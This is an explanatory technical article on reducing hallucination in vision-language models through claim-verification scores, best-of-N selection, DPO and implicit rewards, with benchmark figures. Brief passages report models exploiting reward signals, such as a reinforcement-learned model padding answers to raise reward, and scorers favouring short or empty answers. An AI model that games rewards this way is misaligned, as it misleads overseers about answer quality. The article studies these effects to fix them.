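# Claim-verification scores as inference-time rewards for vision-language models

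## Visual hallucination, claim checking and best-of-N selection

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. Most combine a visual encoder, which turns the image into numerical features, with a large language model, which processes those features together with the user's words. These models often caption photographs and answer questions about them well, but they also describe things that are not there. In this field, a hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support, and faithfulness is the degree to which the image supports the answer's statements. One way to get more faithful answers without retraining the model is to have it answer the same prompt several times and keep the answer that an automated check rates highest.

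*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone, with captions from two different captioning systems. In one caption, she is talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, although there is no bench. In the other, she is just talking on a cell phone. A single vision-language model can also produce both captions because it writes by sampling. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one at random, so two runs on the same image and prompt can diverge after a few words.

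A computer needs a suitable score to choose the second caption, as a person looking at the photograph immediately would. CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human-written ones, is 0.87 for the caption with the bench and 0.54 for the accurate one, so selecting the higher score would give the wrong caption. CIDEr also requires human captions of the same image, which nobody has for a new photograph.

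Best-of-N selection is the general form of the procedure. The model samples N candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the same image and prompt $x$, a scorer $s$ gives each one a number, and the system returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; s(x, y_i).$$

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model's weights, and its output is always one of the N candidates. If every candidate includes the claim that the woman is on a bench, the output will include it too.

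That can easily happen, because many hallucinations are plausible guesses from context. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in LLaVA 1.5, a model openly released in 2023. For ten objects common in living rooms, such as couches and remotes, the model's average hallucination rate was 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% on images of living rooms. A model with this tendency may hallucinate the same couch in most of its samples.

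*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes false objects from wrong attributes, such as a color or count, and from wrong relations between objects that are present. Answers can also fail by omission. Bai and colleagues note that research pays less attention to this because people mind a false object more than a missing one. Omission matters for selection because a scorer that only counts errors will favor candidates that make very few claims.

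Long answers usually mix true and false statements, which makes them hard to judge as a whole. Claim checking therefore extracts claims from the answer, which are short factual statements that can be checked on their own. The faulty caption contains three claims: there is a woman, she is talking on a cell phone, and she is sitting on a bench. A labeler model, usually another vision-language model, judges whether each claim is true of the image. A claim score then combines these judgments into one number for the whole answer. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses minus the number of rejected claims. If the labeler judges correctly, the caption with the bench scores −1 and the other caption scores 0.

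### One signal, two uses

A developer can use those two scores before deployment to train the model. The accurate caption becomes the preferred answer, and the caption with the bench becomes the rejected one. Preference training on thousands of such pairs changes the model's weights so that preferred answers become more likely than rejected ones. The developer can instead leave the weights alone and use the scores at inference, while a user is waiting for an answer. The system then returns the accurate caption and discards the other. Training takes a lot of computation once, while selection adds some computation to every request.

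The form of preference training that matters most here is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the reward of a model's answers while keeping the model close to its starting point. For any given reward function, the best model under that goal has a known formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that is very expensive to compute but depends only on the prompt. When one compares two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels. What is left is a loss that a developer can minimize directly, with no separate reward model:

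$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big) \big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the input (image and prompt), $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of such triples. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference model; RLAIF-V sets it to 0.1.

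At the first training step the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the accurate caption and halves that of the caption with the bench, the loss on this pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The loss depends only on change relative to the reference model, so an answer's high initial probability does not reduce it. The gradient also puts more weight on pairs that the current model orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

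### Three kinds of scorer

At inference, the score used to rank candidates can come from three sources. The most direct is the claim check, which a system runs on every candidate. This needs no further training, and a person can look up which claim lowered a candidate's rank. But the labeler model has to judge every claim in every candidate, and its mistakes about the image carry over into the ranking.

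A separately trained reward model replaces all those judgments with a single pass. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built one by giving a vision-language model a final layer that outputs one number. They trained it on 10,000 human comparisons between answers, using a logistic loss like DPO's but with the difference between two reward scores in place of the difference between log-ratios. The comparisons could come from claim-check verdicts instead of people. More recent reward models use more data. For example, *MM-RLHF* (2025) provides over 120,000 ranked comparison pairs.

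When Sun and colleagues used a plain reward model for reinforcement learning, the trained model earned reward by writing longer answers and did not hallucinate less. To fix this, they gave the reward model extra facts, such as five human captions for each image. That is feasible with annotated training images, but a system choosing among answers about a new photograph has no such captions.

The remaining option is the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. This reward is the scaled log-ratio that appears twice in the loss above, and it rises when training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model. It doesn't require training another scorer, but computing it takes both the trained model and the reference model.

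RLAIF-V uses two of these signals. It builds the preference pairs for DPO from a labeler model's claim scores. For best-of-N selection, it ranks the candidates by the trained model's own implicit reward, averaged over the length of the answer, rather than by claim scores. Yu and colleagues call this self-feedback. The best-of-N gains reported for RLAIF-V are therefore evidence about the implicit reward, and only indirectly about claim checking.

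### How researchers measure faithfulness

Comparing scorers takes a yardstick independent of all of them, generally one that relies on human labels for a fixed set of test images. The oldest in common use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It matches the words of a caption to 80 object categories from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object labels and human captions. An object counts as hallucinated if neither the labels nor the human captions for that image include it. CHAIR has two variants:

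$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

The faulty caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33 and its CHAIR$_s$ is 1.

The captions of 2018 were one sentence long, but researchers now apply CHAIR to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Some papers, such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), treat the whole description as the unit in CHAIR$_s$. A longer text is more likely to contain at least one false object, so CHAIR$_s$ values from different setups are not comparable. CHAIR also does not measure colors, counts, positions or anything outside the 80 categories. A model can improve its CHAIR by mentioning fewer things, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports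 object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the answer mentions.

Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. In the RLHF-V version, which later work on RLAIF-V follows, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects it mentions. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one false object, among answers that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of all COCO object mentions that are false. Neither rate measures how informative an answer is. The RLHF-V model (12.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-4V (13.6%) have similar response-level rates, but Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer.

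Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, measure both sides of this trade-off. They annotated 1,004 images and score free descriptions with four numbers:

- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are false.
- Cover is object recall.
- Hal is the share of answers with any false object.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of likely imaginary ones, which annotators drew up for each image.

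In AMBER's tests, MiniGPT-4 covered 63.0% of the objects but hallucinated in 65.3% of its answers, while Qwen-VL covered 49.4% and hallucinated in 23.6%. AMBER's second part asks yes/no questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects. Accuracy covers all of these questions. Recall is the share of questions with the true answer "no" that the model gets right, precision is the share of its "no" answers that are correct, and F1 combines the two. A model that always answers "yes" therefore has a recall of zero. RLAIF-V reports only this yes/no part, which tests recognition rather than free description. It gives no best-of-N results on it because the answers are a single token long.

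Other benchmarks have a judge assess the answer as a whole. MMHal-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about objects that are not in the picture. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. It does not see the image and relies on a list of the objects in it and a human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues report 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people on whether answers from two models contained a hallucination. But in RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues found the annotations too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, and used human judges instead. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can get high ratings. With only 96 questions, one answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

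MHumanEval, which also comes from RLHF-V, combines 50 samples from Object HalBench with the 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human annotators mark every hallucinated passage of any type. This is probably the most trustworthy of the measures on any single answer, but it is small and expensive to repeat. Its main metric is the share of answers with any hallucination, so an answer with one hallucination counts the same as an answer with ten.

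Yu and colleagues built RefoMB for RLAIF-V to try to get similar reliability from an automatic judge. It has 120 images and 360 instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction, using a human-checked description of the image that averages 706 words. People agreed with 96 of 100 sampled verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench. RefoMB has separate win rates for trustworthiness, which depends on the number of hallucinations, and overall helpfulness. These can differ widely. On the 99-instruction development split, the 12-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model reaches 58.1% on trustworthiness and 28.3% overall. Both rates are relative to GPT-4V, so they do not measure how often a model hallucinates.

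Many published results on selection and preference training concern models from 2023 and 2024, especially LLaVA 1.5. These results are useful for comparing methods on the same model, but they are a poor guide to how often current models hallucinate. Newer models still make such errors. In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators corrected long captions by Google's Gemini-3-Pro and found errors in 26% of the captions for nature photographs and 90% of those for film posters. When asked to mark the wrong words in the captions, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached an F1 of only 0.12 out of a possible 1.

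## Ranking candidate answers by checking their claims

To rank candidates by their claims, a system must reduce each candidate's text to a single number. RLAIF-V does this in four steps. Yu and colleagues use these steps to label training pairs, but a system could also run them on candidates at inference.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Its instructions are to write each fact as a self-contained sentence and to leave out opinions.
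2. A language model turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. The labeler model receives the image and the question. The system reads off the probabilities that it gives to "yes" and to "no" as the answer.
4. The system rejects every claim for which "no" is more probable than "yes", and counts the rejections.

For an answer $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the claim score is

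$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}(y), \qquad n_{\text{rej}}(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_{\text{no}}(c_j) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The first two steps involve only text, so a small model can handle them. Yu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to do both, using 2,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter version. The labeler model, which does the hard part, was LLaVA-NeXT 34B for their smaller model and OmniLMM 12B for their larger one.

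The score doesn't reflect how sure the labeler is, so a claim with a 51% probability of "no" counts the same as one with 99%. The labeler also has to answer without reasoning first. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that taking probabilities from these immediate answers works worse than letting the model reason first. Its alternative is to sample ten reasoned answers per claim and use the share that support the claim as the probability, which requires ten longer outputs for every claim in every candidate.

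### Counts, proportions and the shortest answer

The verdicts can be combined by counting rejections or by taking the proportion of claims that the image supports. *FaithScore* (2023), an early claim score for vision-language models, uses the proportion. The two methods can rank candidates differently. Suppose a model writes three descriptions of a street market. Candidate A is detailed and makes ten claims, of which the labeler rejects two. Candidate B makes four claims, of which the labeler rejects one. Candidate C says only that there are people outdoors, and the labeler accepts this.

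| Candidate | Claims | Rejected | Accepted | Count score | Proportion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | −2 | −0.20 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The count score ranks B above A because B has one error and A has two. The proportion score ranks A above B because the labeler rejected a fifth of A's claims and a quarter of B's. Both scores rank C first, although it gives the user almost no information.

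Other numbers would give the same winner, because 0 is the maximum of both scores and any answer without a rejected claim reaches it. An additional claim can lower the count score but never raise it. An additional accepted claim raises the proportion score only if the answer already has a rejected claim, because it then reduces the share of claims that are rejected.

An extreme case is an answer that makes no claims at all. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) compares an empty radiology report with the one that MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, produced for the same patient. The empty report scored higher in 1.0% to 90.7% of cases, depending on the metric. Metrics that agreed about equally well with radiologists on ordinary reports differed widely on this test, so a metric that works well on ordinary answers may still favor empty ones.

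How much this matters depends on the candidates. A model that samples several answers to "describe this image in detail" will rarely produce one that is a single short sentence. But the candidates will still differ somewhat in length and detail, and both scores will tend to favor the more cautious ones.

To correct a length imbalance in their training data, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. A system answering a user can't discard cases this way because it has to return something for every prompt, so it needs a score that handles differences in length.

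### When the labeler rejects true claims

The example so far assumes that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that the labeler wrongly rejects each true claim with 5% probability, independently of the others. An entirely accurate answer with 20 claims then receives one rejection on average and has a 64% chance of receiving at least one. With five claims, an accurate answer receives 0.25 rejections on average and has a 23% chance of at least one.

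Under the count score, the longer of these two answers loses 55% of the time, wins 9% of the time and otherwise ties. The proportion score removes the difference in averages, since both answers have 5% of their claims rejected on average. The longer answer still loses 50% of the time and wins only 22%, because the shorter one is more likely to have no rejected claims.

Detailed captions can contain even more claims. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed captions from CapMAS, a system that checks claims and then rewrites the caption. The captions averaged 186 words and 29.3 claims, of which a judge accepted 22.3 and rejected 7.0. At a 5% false-rejection rate, a caption with that many claims, all correct, would still average about 1.5 rejections.

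Some false rejections come from splitting the answer into claims, rather than from misreading the image. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which concerns text-only models, gives the example of the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". Without the surrounding text, a checker cannot identify the film and may reject a claim that was true in context. The same thing can happen with "the man is holding a cup" when the photograph shows three men. RLAIF-V tries to prevent this by asking for self-contained sentences. The paper on response length adds a second round, in which a model rewrites each rejected claim to be self-contained and checks it again.

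Other mistakes are visual. Wang and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro mark errors in the DetailVerifyBench captions. Most of the words it marked were correct (precision 0.16), and it missed most of the real errors (recall 0.12). Its recall was much higher for misread text in the image (0.37) than for wrong colors (0.11). Marking individual words in a 200-word caption is harder than answering one yes/no question, so these figures don't estimate a claim check's error rate, but they suggest that 5% is optimistic for difficult images.

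The same benchmark includes errors a language model planted in corrected captions. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.66 on these. A labeler that does well on planted errors may therefore do much worse on errors models make on their own.

### Rewarding what an answer covers

A recall term gives a candidate credit for what it gets right. *FactCorrector* (2026), another paper on text-only models, sets out a common version. If the checker accepts $a$ of an answer's $m$ claims, then

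$$P = \frac{a}{m}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{a}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

$P$ is precision, the proportion of claims that are accepted. $R_K$ rises with each accepted claim until there are $K$ of them, and $F_1@K$ is high only if $P$ and $R_K$ are both high. With $K = 8$, the three descriptions of the street market score 0.89 (A), 0.50 (B) and 0.22 (C), so the most detailed candidate now ranks first and the near-empty one last.

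However, the result depends on $K$. With $K = 1$, candidate C has a perfect score and wins again. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls this constant "semi-arbitrary" when it is set to the median number of claims per dataset, and reports the number of supported claims instead. A single value per dataset suits images even less well, because a crowded market has far more to describe than a blank wall. A system choosing among candidates could set $K$ separately for each image, perhaps to the candidates' median number of accepted claims. In the example, that median is 3 and A still wins.

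One drawback of a recall term is that it rewards false claims the labeler misses, whereas the count score doesn't penalize them. Candidates can also gain from claims that are true but trivial, such as that the picture contains people and a sky.

Schwartz and colleagues avoid $K$ by making a list of what the answer should mention. For each of 69 possible findings on a chest X-ray, a vision-language model estimates the probability $I$ that the finding is present. Before weighting, a report earns

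$$s = \begin{cases} I - \tfrac{3}{4} & \text{if it asserts the finding,} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} - I & \text{if it denies the finding,} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not mention the finding.} \end{cases}$$

Asserting a finding raises a report's score only if the model is more than 75% sure that the finding is there, and denying one raises it only if the model is less than 25% sure. Omitting a finding adds nothing, but the total is divided by the highest total possible for that X-ray, so an omission still lowers a report's score relative to a more complete one. In one case, the model put the probability of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) at 0.80. The radiologist mentioned it and MAIRA-2 did not. Over all findings, the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2's scored 0.04.

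When two reports on the same X-ray had different scores, this score matched radiologists' choice of the better report 73.1% of the time. Counting each tie as half a match lowers this to 64.3%. Schwartz and colleagues also tested a score much like RLAIF-V's, which is minus the number of asserted findings that the image model rates as unlikely. In a study of model-written and human reports, its rank correlation with radiologists' counts of false findings was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for the number of assertions alone. The score may therefore track errors partly because it favors reports that assert less.

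A fixed list works for chest X-rays because radiologists look for a known set of findings, but nobody has such a list for arbitrary photographs. Jain and colleagues measure coverage by having a model answer multiple-choice questions about an image using only its caption. But people had to verify those questions for each test image, which is not possible for a photograph a user has just uploaded.

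### How well claim scores match human judgment

Yu and colleagues tested their claim scores on preference pairs by asking people whether the higher-scoring answer was at least as good as the other. With claim splitting, people agreed for 96.7% of pairs. When the same labeler instead gave each answer one overall rating, based on a long prompt with several criteria, agreement was 66.7%. A scorer that picked at random would do better than 50% on this test, because a pair of equally good answers always counts as agreement.

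The difference carried over to training. On Object HalBench, a LLaVA 1.5 7B model trained on the claim-based pairs had a false object in 20.6% of its answers. When trained on pairs from the overall ratings, the model had a rate of 53.1%, barely below the original model's 54.5%. With claim splitting, a weaker labeler, OmniLMM 12B, reached 90.0% agreement, much higher than the stronger labeler without it.

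Yu and colleagues also compared combining verdicts by count and by proportion. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built from counts and 83.3% of those built from proportions. The model trained on counts had a false object in 13.3% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on proportions. On MHumanEval, the hallucination rates were 41.8% for counts and 53.4% for proportions.

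One possible reason is that the number of claims depends partly on how finely the language model splits the text, so dividing by it adds noise unrelated to the image. People who compare two answers of similar length may also notice which one has more mistakes. This result might not hold for candidates of very different lengths, where the count score is most biased.

The agreement figures may be imprecise, since all four are consistent with a sample of 30 pairs, in which a single pair shifts the result by 3.3 percentage points. They also cover only pairs whose two scores differ. RLAIF-V leaves out pairs with equal scores, but a selector can easily face five candidates with no rejections and must still choose one.

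Yu and colleagues do not report using claim scores to rerank candidates at inference. Their best-of-N results use the implicit reward instead, so it remains unclear how much users would gain if the system picked the candidate with the highest claim score.

### Reranking captions by the objects they mention

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) run a more direct test in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*. They check only claims that a certain object is in the image. The vision-language model that wrote the captions also does the labeling.

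One way to check whether an image contains a bench is to give the model the image and the prompt "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase", rather than ask a yes/no question about the bench. The probability that the model answers "bench" then serves as the confidence that there is one. The prompt leaves out the preceding caption so that the model can't guess the answer from earlier text.

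Liu and colleagues measured how well the probabilities separate real from hallucinated objects using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher value than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. AUROC was 0.85 with the short prompt and 0.69 with the probabilities from the caption itself. The system scores each caption by its average confidence over the objects in it and returns the caption with the highest score.

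The test used 500 COCO images with ten candidates per image. CHAIR$_s$ here is the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image. F1 combines object recall with the share of mentioned objects that are actually in the image.

| Model | CHAIR$_s$ without / with selection | CHAIR$_i$ without / with selection | F1 without / with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 50.0 / 28.8 | 15.4 / 7.3 | 75.1 / 76.7 |
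| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 45.8 / 24.0 | 13.0 / 6.6 | 77.0 / 77.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 60.8 / 34.2 | 18.9 / 9.4 | 71.6 / 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.6 / 16.6 | 9.9 / 4.1 | 74.4 / 72.7 |

These are large improvements for a method that changes no weights and needs no second model, but they came with some loss of coverage. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, object recall fell from 77.1% with a single sample to 70.4% with selection from ten. The selected captions were almost as long as the originals (98 words compared with 101), so checking length alone would not have revealed the drop in recall.

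The form of the score probably contributes to the loss. The model can give only one answer to the short prompt, so all object names share the same total probability. If a caption mentions ten different objects, their average confidence can hardly exceed 0.1, while a caption with two objects could reach 0.5. The score therefore favors captions that mention only a few prominent objects. Separate yes/no questions don't have this limitation, since the labeler can assign a high probability to all ten objects.

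The CHAIR benchmark also suits the method unusually well because it checks whether objects exist, which is what the score estimates. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate overall accuracy from 1 to 10, and the method raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's rating only from 7.50 to 7.75.

A selected caption can still contain false objects, and selecting it discards true details in the other candidates. Liu and colleagues also tried deleting every sentence with a low-confidence object from three candidates and having the model merge the rest. This lowered CHAIR$_s$ further for LLaVA 1.5 7B, to 22.8, and the score for Qwen2.5-VL was 8.4. Unlike selection, however, merging produces new text that no one has checked. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (2026) found that improvements in a set of findings can shrink, grow or reverse once a system turns the findings into a report.

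### Checking only the claims that can change the choice

Candidate answers about the same image often make the same claims, so checking every claim in every answer wastes effort. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a selector that checks each shared claim once and skips claims that cannot change which answer it selects.

Suppose three candidate answers describe a medical scan. The first describes a chest CT with a nodule in the left lung. The second is the same but places the nodule in the right lung. The third matches the first but identifies the scan as an MRI. Best-of-Evidence merges their claims into one list and records each candidate's position on each claim as +1 (asserts it), −1 (denies it) or 0 (neither). The claim that the nodule is in the left lung has the values +1, −1 and +1, so confirming it supports the first and third candidates and counts against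 the second. The system should skip the claim that the scan shows the chest, because all three candidates include it and checking it could not change their order.

The procedure begins with the most common answer among the candidates, which costs nothing to find. Each candidate $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 that initially reflects how frequent its answer is. For each possible check $e$ with cost $c(e)$, the system estimates how much the best score would rise:

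$$\text{value}(e) = \frac{1}{c(e)} \left( \sum_{o} \hat{p}_e(o)\, \max_i s_i(e, o) \;-\; \max_i s_i \right).$$

Here $\hat{p}_e(o)$ is how often this type of check has the outcome $o$, and $s_i(e,o)$ is what the candidate's score would be after that outcome. The system runs the check with the highest value, updates the scores and repeats until it runs out of budget or no remaining check is worth running.

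An outcome moves a candidate's score by an amount that depends on how informative that type of check is:

$$\log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} \;\leftarrow\; \log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} + \alpha_i \log\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

The sign $\alpha_i$ is +1 if the outcome supports the candidate, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it is irrelevant. The index $\kappa$ is 0.5 plus half the difference between the probability that a candidate is correct when the check supports it and the probability that it is correct when the check contradicts it. A check with $\kappa = 0.5$ doesn't help choose between candidates and has no effect. If $\kappa$ is below 0.5, candidates the check supports are less likely to be correct than those it contradicts, so the formula reverses the check's effect.

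Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an ideal case, checking claims shared among candidates can find the correct answer in far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose there are $M$ claims that can each be true or false, and the $N = 2^M$ candidates cover every combination exactly once. If checks never err, each check of a new claim rules out half of the remaining candidates, so $\log_2 N$ checks always find the correct one. A check of a whole candidate usually rules out only that candidate, so the chance of success after $q$ such checks and a final guess is $(q+1)/N$. With 64 candidates, six claim checks are enough, while reaching a 95% chance by checking whole candidates takes 60. Real candidates don't cover every combination and real labelers make mistakes, so this result doesn't predict how many fewer checks would be needed in practice.

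A second result puts a ceiling on the benefit. Let $U$ stand for which candidates are correct, $F$ for what the system knows before any checks, and $T$ for the outcomes of the checks. Under a technical condition on how correctness varies across candidates, the expected gain in accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(U; T \mid F)},$$

where $I(U; T \mid F)$ is the information, in nats, that the checks add about $U$. If they add 0.01 nats, no selection rule can gain more than about 7 percentage points from them.

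### Results on medical questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about medical images. Qwen3-VL-30B generated 16 candidates per question, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B did the checks. Each question had a budget of 16 units. Checking one claim with the larger model used 4 units, judging a whole answer used 8, and a simple check against a fixed vocabulary used 1. The baseline was majority choice, which returns the most frequent answer. The pool ceiling is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate.

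| Dataset | Questions | Majority choice correct | Pool ceiling | Errors fixed / introduced | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 63.3% | 82.1% | 38 / 32 | 0.26 (−0.47 to 0.99) |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 29.3% | 61.5% | 208 / 165 | 0.43 (0.05 to 0.81) |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 36.4% | 65.1% | 240 / 182 | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 33.4% | 64.7% | 20 / 12 | 0.40 (−0.15 to 0.95) |

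All the gains are positive but very small, and two of the four intervals include zero. The method changed relatively few answers, and many of the changes made the answers worse.

It is also unclear whether choosing the checks carefully helped. Best-of-Evidence clearly outperformed random checking only on VQA-Med, by 1.11 points (interval 0.43 to 1.80). That comparison was uneven because the random method could not use judgments of whole answers. When Zhang and colleagues also removed those judgments from Best-of-Evidence on MedXpertQA-MM, it led random checking by three questions out of 2,000.

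A selector can find a correct answer only if at least one candidate is correct. On MedXpertQA-MM, majority choice failed on 1,333 questions, and 706 of these had no correct candidate. Best-of-Evidence fixed only 20 of the other 627. Even a good selector probably couldn't fix all 627, because these are multiple-choice questions with five options and some of the 16 samples will be right by luck. Even so, weak checks limited the results much more than a lack of correct candidates did.

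The checks were weak, as their $\kappa$ values show. Across the four datasets, $\kappa$ ranged from 0.502 to 0.539 for checks of single claims against the whole image, and from 0.608 to 0.715 for judgments of whole answers. On VQA-Med, one whole-answer judgment moves a candidate's score as much as about six single-claim checks but takes as much compute as two.

This seems to contradict RLAIF-V, where splitting answers into claims worked far better than rating them whole. The most important difference is probably the type of answer. RLAIF-V's training data include long descriptions, in which every false claim makes the answer worse. A medical question typically has one short answer that is right or wrong. For the three datasets with open answers, Best-of-Evidence checks five standard points, such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the main finding. Correctly identifying an image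 as a chest X-ray does not help to choose between two diagnoses. The standard points also come from radiology and suit some other images badly. On the pathology images of PathVQA, two of the vocabulary checks had $\kappa$ values of about 0.3, so they were misleading.

Judging a whole answer is also much easier when the answer is short, because it is close to checking the single claim that decides the question. The overall rating in RLAIF-V had to sum up a paragraph under several criteria at once, and the labeler was an open model from 2024. The judge in Best-of-Evidence is a newer model with about seven times as many parameters, so it may have less need to have the task broken down.

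The evaluation may favor whole-answer judgments. When an open answer did not match the reference by simple rules, a model of the same tier as the judge decided whether it was correct. The two models may share mistakes, which would make the judge look more reliable than it is. Shared mistakes cannot fully explain the advantage of whole-answer judgments, though, because $\kappa$ was also higher for whole answers (0.642) than for single claims (0.514) on MedXpertQA-MM, where each answer is a letter from A to E and no model is needed to grade it. Zhang and colleagues also estimated $\kappa$ from the same questions on which they tested the method, so the small gains may be somewhat overstated.

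Majority choice is a strong baseline for short answers, where candidates often match exactly and counting them takes almost no computation. Long descriptions almost never match word for word, so a selector has to measure agreement another way. *CCS* (2026) does this for radiology by choosing the report whose clinical content agrees most with the other samples. Such methods need no labeler model, but they cannot catch a hallucination that most of the candidates share, which a check against the image might catch.

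## Using a preference-trained model as its own scorer

RLAIF-V's self-feedback ranks candidates by the trained model's implicit reward, so it needs no labeler model at inference. Yu and colleagues added it after the first preprint of May 2024, in a version that appeared at CVPR 2025, so some early descriptions of RLAIF-V cover only the training method.

### From preferences to a reward

The score follows from the goal that DPO starts with. For a model $\pi$ and a reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to input $x$, that goal is

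$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Now define a model that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

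$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximize equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its highest, zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best possible model, and solving its formula for the reward gives

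$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. But $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels between candidates for the same image and prompt, just as it does in the DPO loss:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

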